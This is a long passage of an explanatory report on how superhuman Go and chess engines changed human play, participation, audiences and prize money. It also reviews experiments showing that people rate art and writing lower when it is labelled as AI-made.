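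The way both teams measured quality may explain part of the pattern. Once a player has a 98 percent chance of winning, even a poor move hardly changes that chance, so win rates can fail to show improvements late in one-sided games.

Players now probably rely a lot on memory in their first moves and show somewhat better judgement after that. They still do most of the thinking during the game, but less of it in the opening.

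The later stages may also have become harder. Karlan expected people with AI tutors to attempt more difficult things, and there is some evidence that Go professionals have. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how entangled a position is. It treats groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. Two points have a strong link if they are close together and extra stones placed at random would shift KataGo's forecast of who will control both. The position's *tension* is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links, and it is high when a single move can affect several fights at once.

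Cerioli and colleagues found that professional games since 2016 have had more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and nearly as much as games between engines. Among amateurs, stronger players have less tension in their games, so better play alone wouldn't explain the increase. The study also found that people make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while engines in computer tournaments seem to keep their error rates low. Professionals have apparently accepted positions they still find difficult.

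### How often the best players match the engine

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, trains with the engine KataGo every morning. He studies the blue spot that marks its recommended move and tries to understand the reasoning behind it, which he calls "almost like an ascetic practice". According to Live in the Future, a website on AI and work, his moves match the engine's choice 37.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 percent for professionals. The figures come from a 2022 study of the Korean Baduk (Go) League.

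More than a third of Shin Jin-seo's moves match an engine's, but he doesn't necessarily copy all of them, since there is often one obviously good move that any strong player will find. About 40 percent of the moves in Shin and colleagues' data matched KataGo's, and most of those games took place before any superhuman engine existed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 40 percent covers only the first 60 moves of a game and engines differ in what they recommend. But a match rate means little without knowing how often people would have agreed with the engine anyway. Better evidence of the engines' influence is that Shin Jin-seo matches them more often than his rivals do, and that Choi and colleagues saw the rate for professionals in general rise after Leela came out.

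Despite this imitation, no human plays as well as the machines. Beheim notes that no human Go player has reached an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against it.

But a small head start makes a surprisingly large difference. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, losing the first and winning the other two. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes the handicap as roughly one extra move at the start. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that the best human is only slightly worse than the engine move by move, and that the small losses add up to near-certain defeat in an even game.

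### Did the engines cause it?

All of these Go studies are limited by the fact that professionals everywhere got access to superhuman engines at about the same time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no group of players lacked access. Researchers can compare play before and after, but they can't observe how professionals would have played in 2019 if AlphaGo had never existed.

The best argument that engines changed how professionals play is how suddenly the change came. If decision quality barely moved for 66 years and then jumped within a year or two, a gradual cause such as better teaching is unlikely to explain the jump. Choi and colleagues also found that the patterns players chose had been stable until Leela's release.

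Cerioli and colleagues found that tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. They point out that Crazy Stone, an early Go program, appeared shortly before the rise began. But Choi and colleagues put Crazy Stone's rating just below 2,000, when the best humans were around 3,800, and they found no improvement in professionals' moves after a 2015 release of the program. Professionals probably had little to learn from such a weak opponent. Online play and the growing number of professional games seem at least as plausible as causes of the rise. Simply comparing average tension before and after 2016 would credit AlphaGo with a change that was already under way.

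Choi and colleagues partly make up for the missing control group by comparing players who probably used engines more with players who probably used them less. The quality of younger and older professionals' moves followed similar trends until Leela came out, and then the younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points a move more than the older ones. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, improved more than players in Japan. Since older and Japanese players used engines too, these comparisons probably understate the effect.

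Scoring players' moves with engines similar to the ones they study may also be circular. A player could score higher by imitating the engine without becoming harder for other people to beat. That seems unlikely when the engine is so much stronger than any human, and results against human opponents provide a check that doesn't depend on engine evaluations. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019, though they might have pulled ahead for other reasons.

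Chess offers a better comparison because chess computers reached some countries long before others. Western Europeans could buy them from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union mostly had to wait until after 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that Western players gained on Soviet players after 1977 and that Soviet players started to catch up after 1989, as would be expected if chess computers help people improve. The published version covers more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

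The end of the Cold War changed much more for Soviet players than their access to computers, so the catch-up alone would be weak evidence that computers helped them. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore used a quirk of the early machines, which were more useful opponents for someone playing White. Players with access to them improved more with White than with Black, which is hard to explain by political or economic changes.

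Only players weaker than the available machines benefited from them. This may explain why Choi and colleagues found large gains among the best Go professionals as well as the worst, since by 2017 every player was weaker than the machines. In chess, strong players had to wait longer to benefit. Beheim cites work by Bilalić and colleagues which found that chess skill rose noticeably after Deep Blue's victory, especially among young players in the early 2000s. Much stronger engines have appeared since, but skill has not clearly jumped again.

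Training with a computer also had a drawback. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players with access to one were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, probably because computers don't make mistakes from fatigue and so gave them little practice at it. Players gained most from computers in places where there were few chess events and good opponents were hard to find. Players with computers also entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that some had been going partly for practice they could now get at home.

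## Players, audiences and money in chess and Go

Chess has boomed since 1997, even as computers have improved, though mostly on phones. Go has lost players in Japan, but the decline began well before AlphaGo.

### Chess boomed long after Deep Blue

According to Averre, Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members. The number of active players is smaller, because these totals include people who signed up during a lockdown and gave up after a week, and some people have several accounts.

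The number of games is more informative. Chess.com's users played almost 2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Viswanathan Anand, now deputy president of FIDE, says the newer fans play a couple of games a day on their phones. At that rate, with two players per game, it would take about 30 million people to produce that total, or about a ninth of the accounts. The estimate is crude, because many members play less often and some may play against bots.

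Engines don't explain much of the boom. It came 23 years after Deep Blue's victory, during a pandemic that kept people at home, and *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, reached number one on Netflix in 63 countries after its release in October 2020. But engines didn't prevent it. People who took up chess that year chose a game that a free program on their phone could play better than the world champion. Most of them were never going to be the best player, so they lost nothing by engines being better.

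Federation records are of little use for measuring the boom because they leave out people who never join a club or enter an official tournament. Anand says many of the newer fans have never been to a chess club.

Prize money hasn't risen with the number of players. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played their 1990 title match for $3 million. Ding Liren and Gukesh played for $2.5 million in 2024, roughly a third as much after inflation. Two matches are weak evidence of a trend, and the money depends on finding a generous host or sponsor. Still, Averre describes chess as "commercially underdeveloped" for a game so popular, and FIDE's new president, the billionaire Timur Turlov, is trying to find it more sponsors.

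### Go was shrinking in Japan before AlphaGo

Japan has better figures for Go, because a government survey counts players, including those who play on a computer. The numbers for Go and shogi (Japanese chess) come from *日本棋院経営改革委員会中間報告概要* (2025), a summary of a reform committee's findings published by Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go organisation. The percentages show the change since the previous survey.

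| Players in Japan (thousands) | 2006 | 2011 | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2,046 | 1,528 (−25%) | 1,401 (−8%) | 1,046 (−25%) |
| Shogi | 4,416 | 3,929 (−11%) | 3,633 (−8%) | 3,370 (−7%) |

The number of Go players in Japan fell by a quarter between the last two columns, but this is weak evidence that AlphaGo drove people away. Go had lost the same proportion between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a top professional in an even game. The pandemic also closed many places to play before the 2021 survey.

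Shogi players went through the same thing in 2017, when the program Ponanza beat the holder of the Meijin, one of the game's most prestigious titles. The number of players fell no faster afterwards than before. Sota Fujii, a teenage prodigy who became a national celebrity that year, may have helped, but losing to a machine doesn't seem to be enough to make people abandon a game.

A more recent survey suggests that Go remains a small hobby. Japan Productivity Center's *レジャー白書2026* (2026), a white paper on leisure, reports that 1.0 percent of 3,279 people played Go in 2025 and 4.2 percent played shogi. The Go figure is imprecise because it represents only about 33 people. In the same survey, 2.6 percent said they would like to play Go or keep playing, so roughly another 1.6 percent might take it up. The average number of different leisure activities per person in Japan also fell, from 12.3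 in 2019 to 10.0 in 2025.

The money has held up better than the number of players. In the 2023 financial year, tournaments brought Nihon Ki-in 1.64 billion yen, about 60 percent of its regular income, and the committee says this revenue hasn't fallen much. But tournaments have become less profitable, and the organisation has run deficits in most of the past 30 years. The committee partly blames the growing number of professionals the organisation supports, which rose from 308 in 1985 to 426 in 2023. Payments to them now take up more than half its income. Membership fees, a smaller source of income, fell by 4 percent in the year to March 2025, from 397 million yen to 380 million, according to Nihon Ki-in's accounts.

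The committee worries about attracting fans in the age of AI. Its main proposal is to stop aiming most of its marketing at people who already play well and to reach those who are just curious about Go, which has little to do with AI.

### Korea, China and the rest of the world

Figures for South Korea, Lee Sedol's home country, are less consistent. John Fairbairn, in the forum thread *The shape of go in Korea* (2011), cites an official estimate of 7.7 million players in a population of 49 million, or about 16 percent. A 2016 Gallup Korea survey found that 23 percent of adults enjoyed Go, down from 26 percent earlier. People can enjoy Go without playing it, so these figures don't show growth from 16 to 23 percent.

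Myongji University used the Gallup survey to justify closing its Go department, the only one in Korea. *Korea's only university department teaching 'Go' faces closure* (Ko, 2022) reports that only 9 percent of people aged 20 to 35 were interested in the game. Nam Chi-hyung, the department's head, objected that Gallup had done the survey before Lee played AlphaGo. She also argued that Go had a bright future because most players were elderly and Korea's elderly population was growing. That may be true for a while, but Go will eventually need new players to replace them.

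Myongji University's Go department stopped admitting students in 2025. Lee Tae-hee reports in *Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says* that 69 students, staff and would-be applicants asked a court to block the plan and lost. The closure can't simply be attributed to AlphaGo, since the university's original list of closures also included mathematics, physics, chemistry and philosophy. The Korea Times' *Korean universities shutter departments as student enrollments plunge* (2024) reports that universities across Korea are closing departments for lack of students, and puts the country's school-age population at only 7.15 million.

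Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the AlphaGo match live, that a hashtag about it got 200 million page views on the social network Weibo, and that sales of Go boards jumped in Korea. Lee Sedol (2024) recalls in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match. He was writing on Google's own blog and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of a lasting increase.

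Television can produce a similar spike without any AI. Asia Business Daily's *'The Glory' Song Hye-kyo, Meticulously Preparing Revenge While Playing Baduk* reports that while Netflix was showing a revenge drama whose heroine plays Go, a Korean online shop sold 134 percent more Go products than a year earlier. Sales of Go books rose by 67 percent. We can't tell from either the match or the drama how many of the buyers were still playing a year later.

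The Korean government also supports Go. Asia Business Daily's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI* describes plans for a five-storey Go stadium and an AI system for assessing players' strength. Because so much public money is involved, new facilities are a poor measure of what players want.

Elsewhere, organised Go was growing in some ways and shrinking in others even before AlphaGo. The International Go Federation's *Go Population Survey* (2016) asked national associations about the previous five years in January and February 2016, just before Lee's match. Paid membership had fallen in 15 countries, risen in 5 and held steady in 25. The number of tournament players had risen in 17 countries and fallen in 11. Many answers were estimates, but they suggest that fewer people were paying to join an association even where tournaments were attracting more players.

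AI has helped women who play Go. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, describes how women had little access to the male circles where the strongest professionals trained. Now they can study with the same engines as the men. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo.

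### People watching engines and people watching people

Chess spectators want something other than the best possible moves, or they would watch engines. They could do so in August 2018, when Chess.com entered two dozen engines in a tournament that ran nonstop for a month and streamed it on the video site Twitch, along with the lines each program was calculating. Stockfish won the 200-game final. The engines were still playing that November, when "the chess universe," in The New Atlantis's words, was watching Magnus Carlsen defend his title against Fabiano Caruana in London.

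Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, claims that people don't care about two computers playing each other. Park Jeong-sang, a Korean Go commentator whom Griffin quotes, says much the same about Go, arguing that games between AIs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be thrilling. Both men are giving their impressions and cite no viewing figures. Engines do have some followers, and Pete Cilento of Chess.com said that Leela Chess Zero had gained many fans because it "plays superhuman chess in a human way".

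Spectators seem to need a person with something at stake and a result they can't predict. The AlphaGo match had both, since most people expected Lee to win. An even game against today's engines would have no suspense, but a handicap can restore it. Lantz says that before Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo in July 2026, professionals had played many games against AI, but mostly casual ones at a minute a move. Shin's was the first serious match of its kind for significant prize money, and a two-stone handicap gave him a real chance.

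Coverage of this year's world chess championship also suggests that people follow the players more than the moves. ChessBase's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reviews the international press and lists the recurring themes as the players' youth, their contrasting results over the past year and the psychological strain of a title match. Other articles explored Sindarov's personality.

Engines can still spoil human games for spectators by making them more alike. In 2021 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who had lost to AlphaGo four years earlier, said it was tiring and painful to watch the same openings over and over, and that he felt the same way as the fans. In chess, many commentators think preparation with computers also makes draws more common at the top. All twelve regular games between Carlsen and Caruana were drawn, which had never happened before in a title match. The New Atlantis notes,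 though, that draws were becoming more frequent long before engines existed.

### Engines as scoreboards

Most viewers can't tell who is winning a game between grandmasters, so broadcasters display an engine's evaluation, measured roughly in pawns. A score of +0.46 means White is slightly better, and −2.00 means Black has a decisive advantage. Many broadcasts show the score as a bar that fills with white or black as the evaluation changes.

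The Norwegian programmer Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular website with live engine analysis of Carlsen's games, said chess works on television in Norway because a Norwegian is playing and because the computer analysis makes the games dramatic. Viewers can see a blunder like Gukesh's before the player notices it, but only because the players have no access to the engine.

The same display can lead viewers to criticise Carlsen unfairly for missing a move that they could never have found or explained themselves. Turlov complains that broadcasts still don't show casual fans why a position is interesting. He would like to show the possibilities and threats a grandmaster is considering, and even track where on the board the player is looking.

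The official broadcast in Geneva went some way towards this. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) lists a move predictor, estimates of each player's winning chances, graphics of their time use, and a record of the evaluation. Viewers can learn about the position from the evaluation, but they learn about the player facing it from the predicted move and the time left on the clock. The broadcast also had three human commentators, although viewers could have got the best move from an engine for free.

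### Human-plus-engine chess

For a while it looked as if people and engines might compete together. Kasparov promoted "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which both players could freely consult a computer during the game, and played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in 1998. The New Atlantis reported in 2019 that these teams beat any engine playing alone, and that the best human partners weren't always very good at ordinary chess. Many people took this as a model for work with AI, in which machines would make people more useful instead of replacing them.

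Centaur chess has since largely disappeared from the top level. A human partner helps only by noticing the engine's mistakes, and engines make fewer as they improve. Strong engines also draw most of their games against each other, which leaves few results for a human partner to change. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish in a match reported in 2018, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Centaur chess also makes it hard for spectators to know whether the ideas they admire are the human's or the engine's.

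Professionals still use engines to prepare for games, but not while playing. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's best chess players, warned against relying on them too much even in preparation. He said that if you get used to looking at computer lines, your brain won't switch on when you have to play.

### Does chess tell us about other work?

Scott thinks, based on chess, that people will be "extremely disinterested" in anything that doesn't involve humans, so AI will remain a tool that people use to do things for one another. The Decoder reports that Kasparov has also said AI hasn't hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players.

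The essay *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) objects that chess is entertainment, and its money ultimately comes from spectators, through tickets or sponsorship. If spectators want to watch people, tournament organisers will provide people, however much better engines play. Businesses that sell a useful product face a different kind of pressure.

The essay's example is data labelling. Suppose almost everyone thinks a person should supervise the work, and supervision adds 10 percent to its cost. One producer drops the supervisors and sells equally good labels for less. Even if most customers refuse to buy these labels, the few who do will have lower costs and can eventually price their competitors out of business. Consumers at the end of a long supply chain, according to the essay, neither see nor care who labelled the data, just as many people buy cheap clothes despite knowing about bad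 conditions in the factories.

The pressure does run in this direction, but it is weaker than the argument implies. If labels make up 5 percent of a company's costs, saving 10 percent on them lowers its total costs by only half a percent. Customers who care about human supervision might gladly pay that difference if they could check that the supervision was real. A company that overpays for labels may lose business to a rival, but the argument doesn't apply to someone who buys an expensive theatre ticket for personal enjoyment, because that person has no business to lose.

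We can put the buyer's choice as a simple condition. Someone will choose the human version when

value of human involvement > extra price + value of any lost quality

Spectators at a chess tournament lose almost nothing by watching humans instead of stronger machines, because they have no use for the better moves they are missing. With a medical scan, the loss from choosing a human could be enormous. A patient might value having a human radiologist at $50, but should still prefer the machine if it is much less likely to miss a tumour. As machines get better and cheaper, people have to care more about human involvement to keep choosing it.

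*Autonomy in chess vs markets* predicts that theatre, live music and sport will survive as chess has, because their audiences decide directly whether to see people or machines. The table extends the comparison to other activities.

| Activity | What people mainly want from it | Does it resemble chess? |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, theatre, live music | To watch people perform | Yes |
| Baking or climbing as a hobby | To do it themselves | Yes, as long as nobody depends on the result |
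| Teaching or nursing | A result, and often a person's attention | Partly |
| Reading scans, labelling data, writing payroll software | A correct result | No |

Some work in chess is valued for its results. Before engines, grandmasters relied on human assistants, known as seconds, to help them find good moves before a match. Spectators did not pay to watch this work, and the players who employed seconds needed accurate analysis. Engines took over much of that analysis, although top players still employ people to help them use it.

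Amateurs have lost something similar. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, Sam Kahn remembers that the best part of a tournament used to come after the game, when the two players argued over what they should have done and anyone nearby could join in. These arguments were fun partly because nobody could look up the answer. At a more recent tournament, he and his opponent went to buy a sandwich after a draw they had both enjoyed. While they waited in line, his opponent typed the moves into an engine, which showed them one blunder after another.

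One reader of the essay replied that sonar hasn't ruined fishing for people who just want a day on the water, and advised Kahn to find opponents who feel the same way about chess. That might work, but only if his opponents kept their phones in their pockets too. Participation figures can't measure this loss, because Kahn and his opponent still count as having played chess that day.

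## Experiments that change only the label on a work

Readers can't see who wrote a story, so researchers can change what readers believe about the author without changing the text. In a label experiment, participants all rate the same work, but researchers randomly tell some that a person made it and others that an AI did. Since only the label differs, any gap in average ratings beyond chance comes from beliefs about the maker. This gap is the human premium, measured by how much people like the work rather than how much they would pay for it.

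For *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), the AI model Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words. Some readers saw a line crediting "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", others saw Claude credited, and a third group saw no author line. Experiments that change only the label nearly always involve lying to someone, in this case the readers who were told J. Taylor was the author.

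### How much the label matters

Several teams published experiments of this kind in 2023, soon after chatbots and image generators reached the public. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) randomly labelled paintings as human-made or AI-made. People liked the paintings more, and found them more beautiful, profound and valuable, when they were labelled as human-made. In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues (2023) found the same preference in four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants thought works labelled as AI-made were less creative and felt less awe. According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the difference in one of these experiments came entirely from people who believed that creativity is uniquely human.

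Horton, White and Iyengar also published six experiments in 2023, the oldest from 2017. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half labeled as made by people and half as made by AI. They rated the pictures labeled as AI lower, although more than 70 percent said they couldn't have told the difference without the labels.

Psychologists usually report such gaps as Cohen's d:

d = (average rating with human label − average rating with AI label) / standard deviation of the ratings

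By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If d is 0.24, a random reader who saw the human label gives a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect.

The d of 0.24 comes from the largest project so far, in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran sixteen experiments on poems and stories between March 2023 and June 2024, with a total of 27,491 participants. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* puts the average drop in ratings at 6.2 percent, or about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7. The trade magazine Novamag gives the value of d in *The authenticity penalty* and reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

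Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how three researchers spent much of their project trying to eliminate the lower ratings readers give to writing labeled as AI-generated. They switched between poetry and prose, and between human characters and aliens, animals and robots. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge coherence. None of these changes reliably removed the penalty. It also appeared when they used prize-winning stories by human writers and told some readers that an AI had written them, so weak AI prose can't be the reason for it.

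For pictures, the best summary is *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools many experiments. It found that an AI label had a small negative effect on emotional responses and liking (27 studies) and a moderate one on judgments of meaning, which include the skill and creativity people see in a work (26 studies). The label also had a small effect on how people perceived features such as colour, though only six studies measured this. The results varied a lot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that older participants reacted more strongly than younger ones, and that online experiments found more bias than those in laboratories and galleries. Many of the experiments also described the AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how artists use it.

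The evidence on music is less consistent. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, several of which found no bias. In one series, a label crediting an AI composer made people like classical excerpts less, but not electronic ones, perhaps because people already expect electronic music to sound like a machine. In the paper's own experiment, 178 people each listened to 18 AI-generated excerpts. Their attitudes towards AI predicted how much they liked the music better than anything else measured, including personality and musical taste.

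Todasco and Cesare found no reliable effect of the label on their two stories. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. The 0.20-point gap corresponds to a d of about 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. This doesn't contradict the larger project, because the study had only about 80 readers per label, and it takes around 270 per label to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.24.

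Authorship labels also influence AI models. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) asked people and language models to judge literary style. People favoured work labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and the models favoured it by 34.3 points. Haverals suggests that models pick up this bias from their training data. A publisher who asked a language model to predict how readers would react to an AI label would probably get an overestimate of their bias.

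It is unclear whether the penalty will fade. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average effect of d = −0.21 against AI. Resistance was much weaker in experiments since 2020 than in earlier ones. But most of those experiments concern areas like management and financial advice, where better AI gives people a reason to change their minds. Raj, Berg and Seamans found no such decline in creative writing, although the models improved considerably while the researchers were collecting data.

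### Do people mark AI down or mark humans up?

When people rate works labelled as human above works labelled as AI, the difference doesn't show whether the human label raised ratings or the AI label lowered them. One way to find out is to add a third group that sees no label. Horton, White and Iyengar tried this with 415 people, who judged pictures with an AI label to be less skilful and less expensive than pictures with no label. This could be a penalty for AI, but people in an earlier test had taken most of the same pictures for human work, so the group without labels may have rated them as if they were labelled human.

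Todasco and Cesare's data show the same problem. They asked readers to guess how long the author had spent on the story.

| Author line | Guessed writing time (geometric mean) | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| AI | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

Readers who saw no author line guessed a figure about half as high as readers told that a person wrote the story, but 12 times as high as those told that an AI did, so most of them were probably imagining a person. Yet they gave the lowest ratings. The differences in ratings are small enough to be chance, but they don't support treating an unlabeled story as a neutral midpoint. As long as people assume a human author by default, comparison with an unlabeled story can't show whether readers are penalizing AI work or giving human work a bonus.

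But human work can also gain from comparison with AI work. In three further experiments, Horton, White and Iyengar showed people two pictures in a row. People rated a second picture with a human label more highly if the first had an AI label than if the first had a human label too. This contrast effect appeared in a representative sample of 709 Americans who saw a wide range of pictures. The researchers conclude that AI art could make audiences appreciate human creativity more. That may be too hopeful, because they measured the effect moments after people saw the first picture, and someone who sees AI images all day may stop noticing the contrast.

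The gap between labels also looks larger when people can compare them. When each person saw both labels, Horton, White and Iyengar found differences even in how colourful and complex the pictures seemed. When each person saw only one, those differences disappeared, but ratings of skill and price still differed. In *Not all AI is created equal*, resistance to AI is about twice as strong in experiments where the same people judge both versions (d = −0.38) as in those where each person judges only one (d = −0.19).

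Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, found a preference for human art when 102 people had to choose between two works, but not reliably when 250 people rated works one at a time. They conclude that rating scales are too blunt to detect a real preference, and that choosing between works is closer to how people encounter art. Alternatively, people who see both kinds of work side by side may guess what the experiment is about and answer accordingly.

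Both could be true, and which design is more realistic depends on the situation. Someone browsing a print shop with a "made by humans" shelf is comparing works, unlike someone halfway through a novel. Comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Raj, Berg and Seamans still found a penalty when they gave each reader only one work and one label.

### Effort, a mind or authenticity

Audiences might rate AI work lower because they believe that it took no effort, that no one with feelings made it, or that it is inauthentic. Labels change all three beliefs. People's guesses of how long a work took to write differed by a factor of 23 depending on the label. In the 2022 study *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, people rated the artist as much more sensitive when they were told it was a human rather than an AI (d = 0.68), but the difference in the emotion they felt themselves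 was about half as large (d = 0.35). Labels generally seem to change what people think of the maker more than how they experience the work.

Researchers usually compare the explanations with a *mediation analysis*. They also ask participants to rate the suspected cause, such as how authentic the story seems. Then they check whether the label still predicts liking among people who found the story equally authentic. If it doesn't, they say authenticity mediates the effect.

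Authenticity explains the penalty best in these comparisons. It accounted for the penalty in every experiment by Raj, Berg and Seamans that measured it, and it still predicted ratings after they controlled for the other possible explanations. But in one experiment with 2,753 readers, ratings of effort, emotional response, meaningfulness, humanness and authenticity could each account for the whole penalty alone. Readers who dislike a story tend to rate it lower on everything, so almost any of these ratings can look like a cause. Calling a story inauthentic may also be little more than another way of saying that a person didn't make it.

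Todasco and Cesare's figures on effort show how mediation can mislead. The analysis splits the label's total effect in two:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of label on guessed effort × effect of guessed effort on enjoyment)

For one of the stories, *The Endless Summer*, the AI label lowered guessed effort by 2.476 units on a logarithmic scale, and each additional unit of guessed effort was associated with 0.401 more points of enjoyment. If guessed effort affected enjoyment that much, the label should have lowered enjoyment by about one point. Instead, readers enjoyed the story 0.11 points more with the AI label. The label would also need to have directly raised enjoyment by 1.11 points, which is hard to believe. More likely, readers who enjoyed the story guessed that it had taken longer to write. Enjoyment of the other story did fall by roughly the amount predicted from guessed effort,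 so effort may still matter, but it would be surprising if it mattered a great deal when a 23-fold difference in guessed effort left average ratings almost unchanged.

Changing the suspected cause directly is a better test. Raj, Berg and Seamans had some participants first read an article about the impressive emotional abilities of AI. The article had raised people's opinion of those abilities in an earlier trial, but reading it didn't shrink the penalty. Giving the AI a name and a gender didn't reliably help either. These results count against the idea that people mainly miss a mind behind the work, though one article is unlikely to convince anyone that an AI has had emotional experiences of its own.

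Their experiments on collaboration are even harder to reconcile with that explanation. When readers heard that a person had written a story with an AI's help, they marked it down as much as if the AI had written it alone. For the prize-winning stories, the drop was 0.39 points in both cases. Readers gave no credit for the human mind behind the collaborative stories, perhaps because they couldn't tell which parts were the person's own. Horton, White and Iyengar found a milder effect for paintings, where people rated collaborations below human work but above AI work.

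Rebecca Ponce de Leon and Mike White propose that people stop looking for meaning in a work once they think an AI made it. Columbia Business School describes their five studies, which used paintings and poems in settings including museums and a corporate lobby. When people believed a work was AI-made, they felt less awe and less empathy for the people it depicted, such as disaster survivors. In some cases they were also less likely to give money afterwards.

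If this is right, helping people find a meaning should reduce the penalty, and it did in *Where does the bias begin?* (2026). Viewers who got no help rated pictures 0.40 points lower when the pictures were labeled as AI. For viewers who got cues about how to interpret the pictures, the published averages imply a gap of only about 0.12 points. This is a single experiment with fewer than 150 people, but unlike the mediation analyses, it changed the suspected cause, and the penalty changed too.

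### When nobody says who made it

Most pictures and songs people come across online carry no trustworthy label, so people form their own beliefs about who or what made them. In *Beauty is human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how those beliefs relate to how much people like the work.

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a test with 50 pictures. Human artists had made 24 of them, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to modern digital illustrations, and image generators had made the other 26. The organiser had left out AI images with obvious flaws such as malformed hands. For each picture, 11,123 people said whether a human or an AI had made it, and at the end they could name a favourite. The typical respondent got 60 percent right, where guessing would give 50.

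Chen and colleagues analysed the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its maker. These people thought a human had made their favourite 76.6 percent of the time. Other respondents thought so of the same pictures only 54.6 percent of the time. Some people call everything human, and some pictures look human to everyone, so the researchers removed both influences with this model:

judged human = β × favourite + person's general tendency + picture's general appearance + error

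Here "favourite" is 1 for the respondent's favourite picture and 0 for every other picture. The estimate of β is 22.1 percentage points, meaning that respondents were 22.1 points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite than their habits and the picture's looks would predict.

The link between liking a picture best and thinking a human made it was positive for all 50 pictures. Very few people mistook the AI picture *Ancient Gate* for human work, but 22 percent of those who liked it best did, compared with 9 percent of everyone else. The effect was almost as large for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people weren't simply recognising good human art.

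Chen and colleagues checked whether recognising famous paintings explained the link between liking a picture and judging it human-made, but the link was just as strong among people who had never seen any of the pictures before. To account for people who might call everything in a style they like human, they compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to judge alike, which reduced the link to between 19 and 20 points. The link was as strong among people who said they looked for small errors, such as extra fingers, as among people who said they treated good art as human.

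Respondents rated their opinion of AI art from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). Surprisingly, those with a negative opinion were not much less likely to like AI-made works than those with a positive one.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite was AI-made | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Believed an AI-made favourite was human | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
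| Favourite was AI-made and believed human | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |
| Link between favourite and "human" (points) | 24.8 | 24.7 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 16.6 |

The harshest critics avoided AI art only slightly, since someone choosing a favourite at random would pick an AI picture 52 percent of the time. They had the highest overall accuracy of any group on the test. But when they mistook an AI picture for a human one, it usually looked human to other people too, and they were more convinced than others that a person had made it.

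The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a difficult test, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people or pictures. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which 230 people read five poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. Participants rated each poem's quality on a seven-point scale before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote the poem.

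Judging by quality misled these readers because they rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, with averages of 5.30 and 4.18. They guessed correctly only 47.3 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers and viewers in other experiments have also preferred AI work when they didn't know AI had made it. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), people choosing between a human picture and an AI picture tended to pick the AI one.

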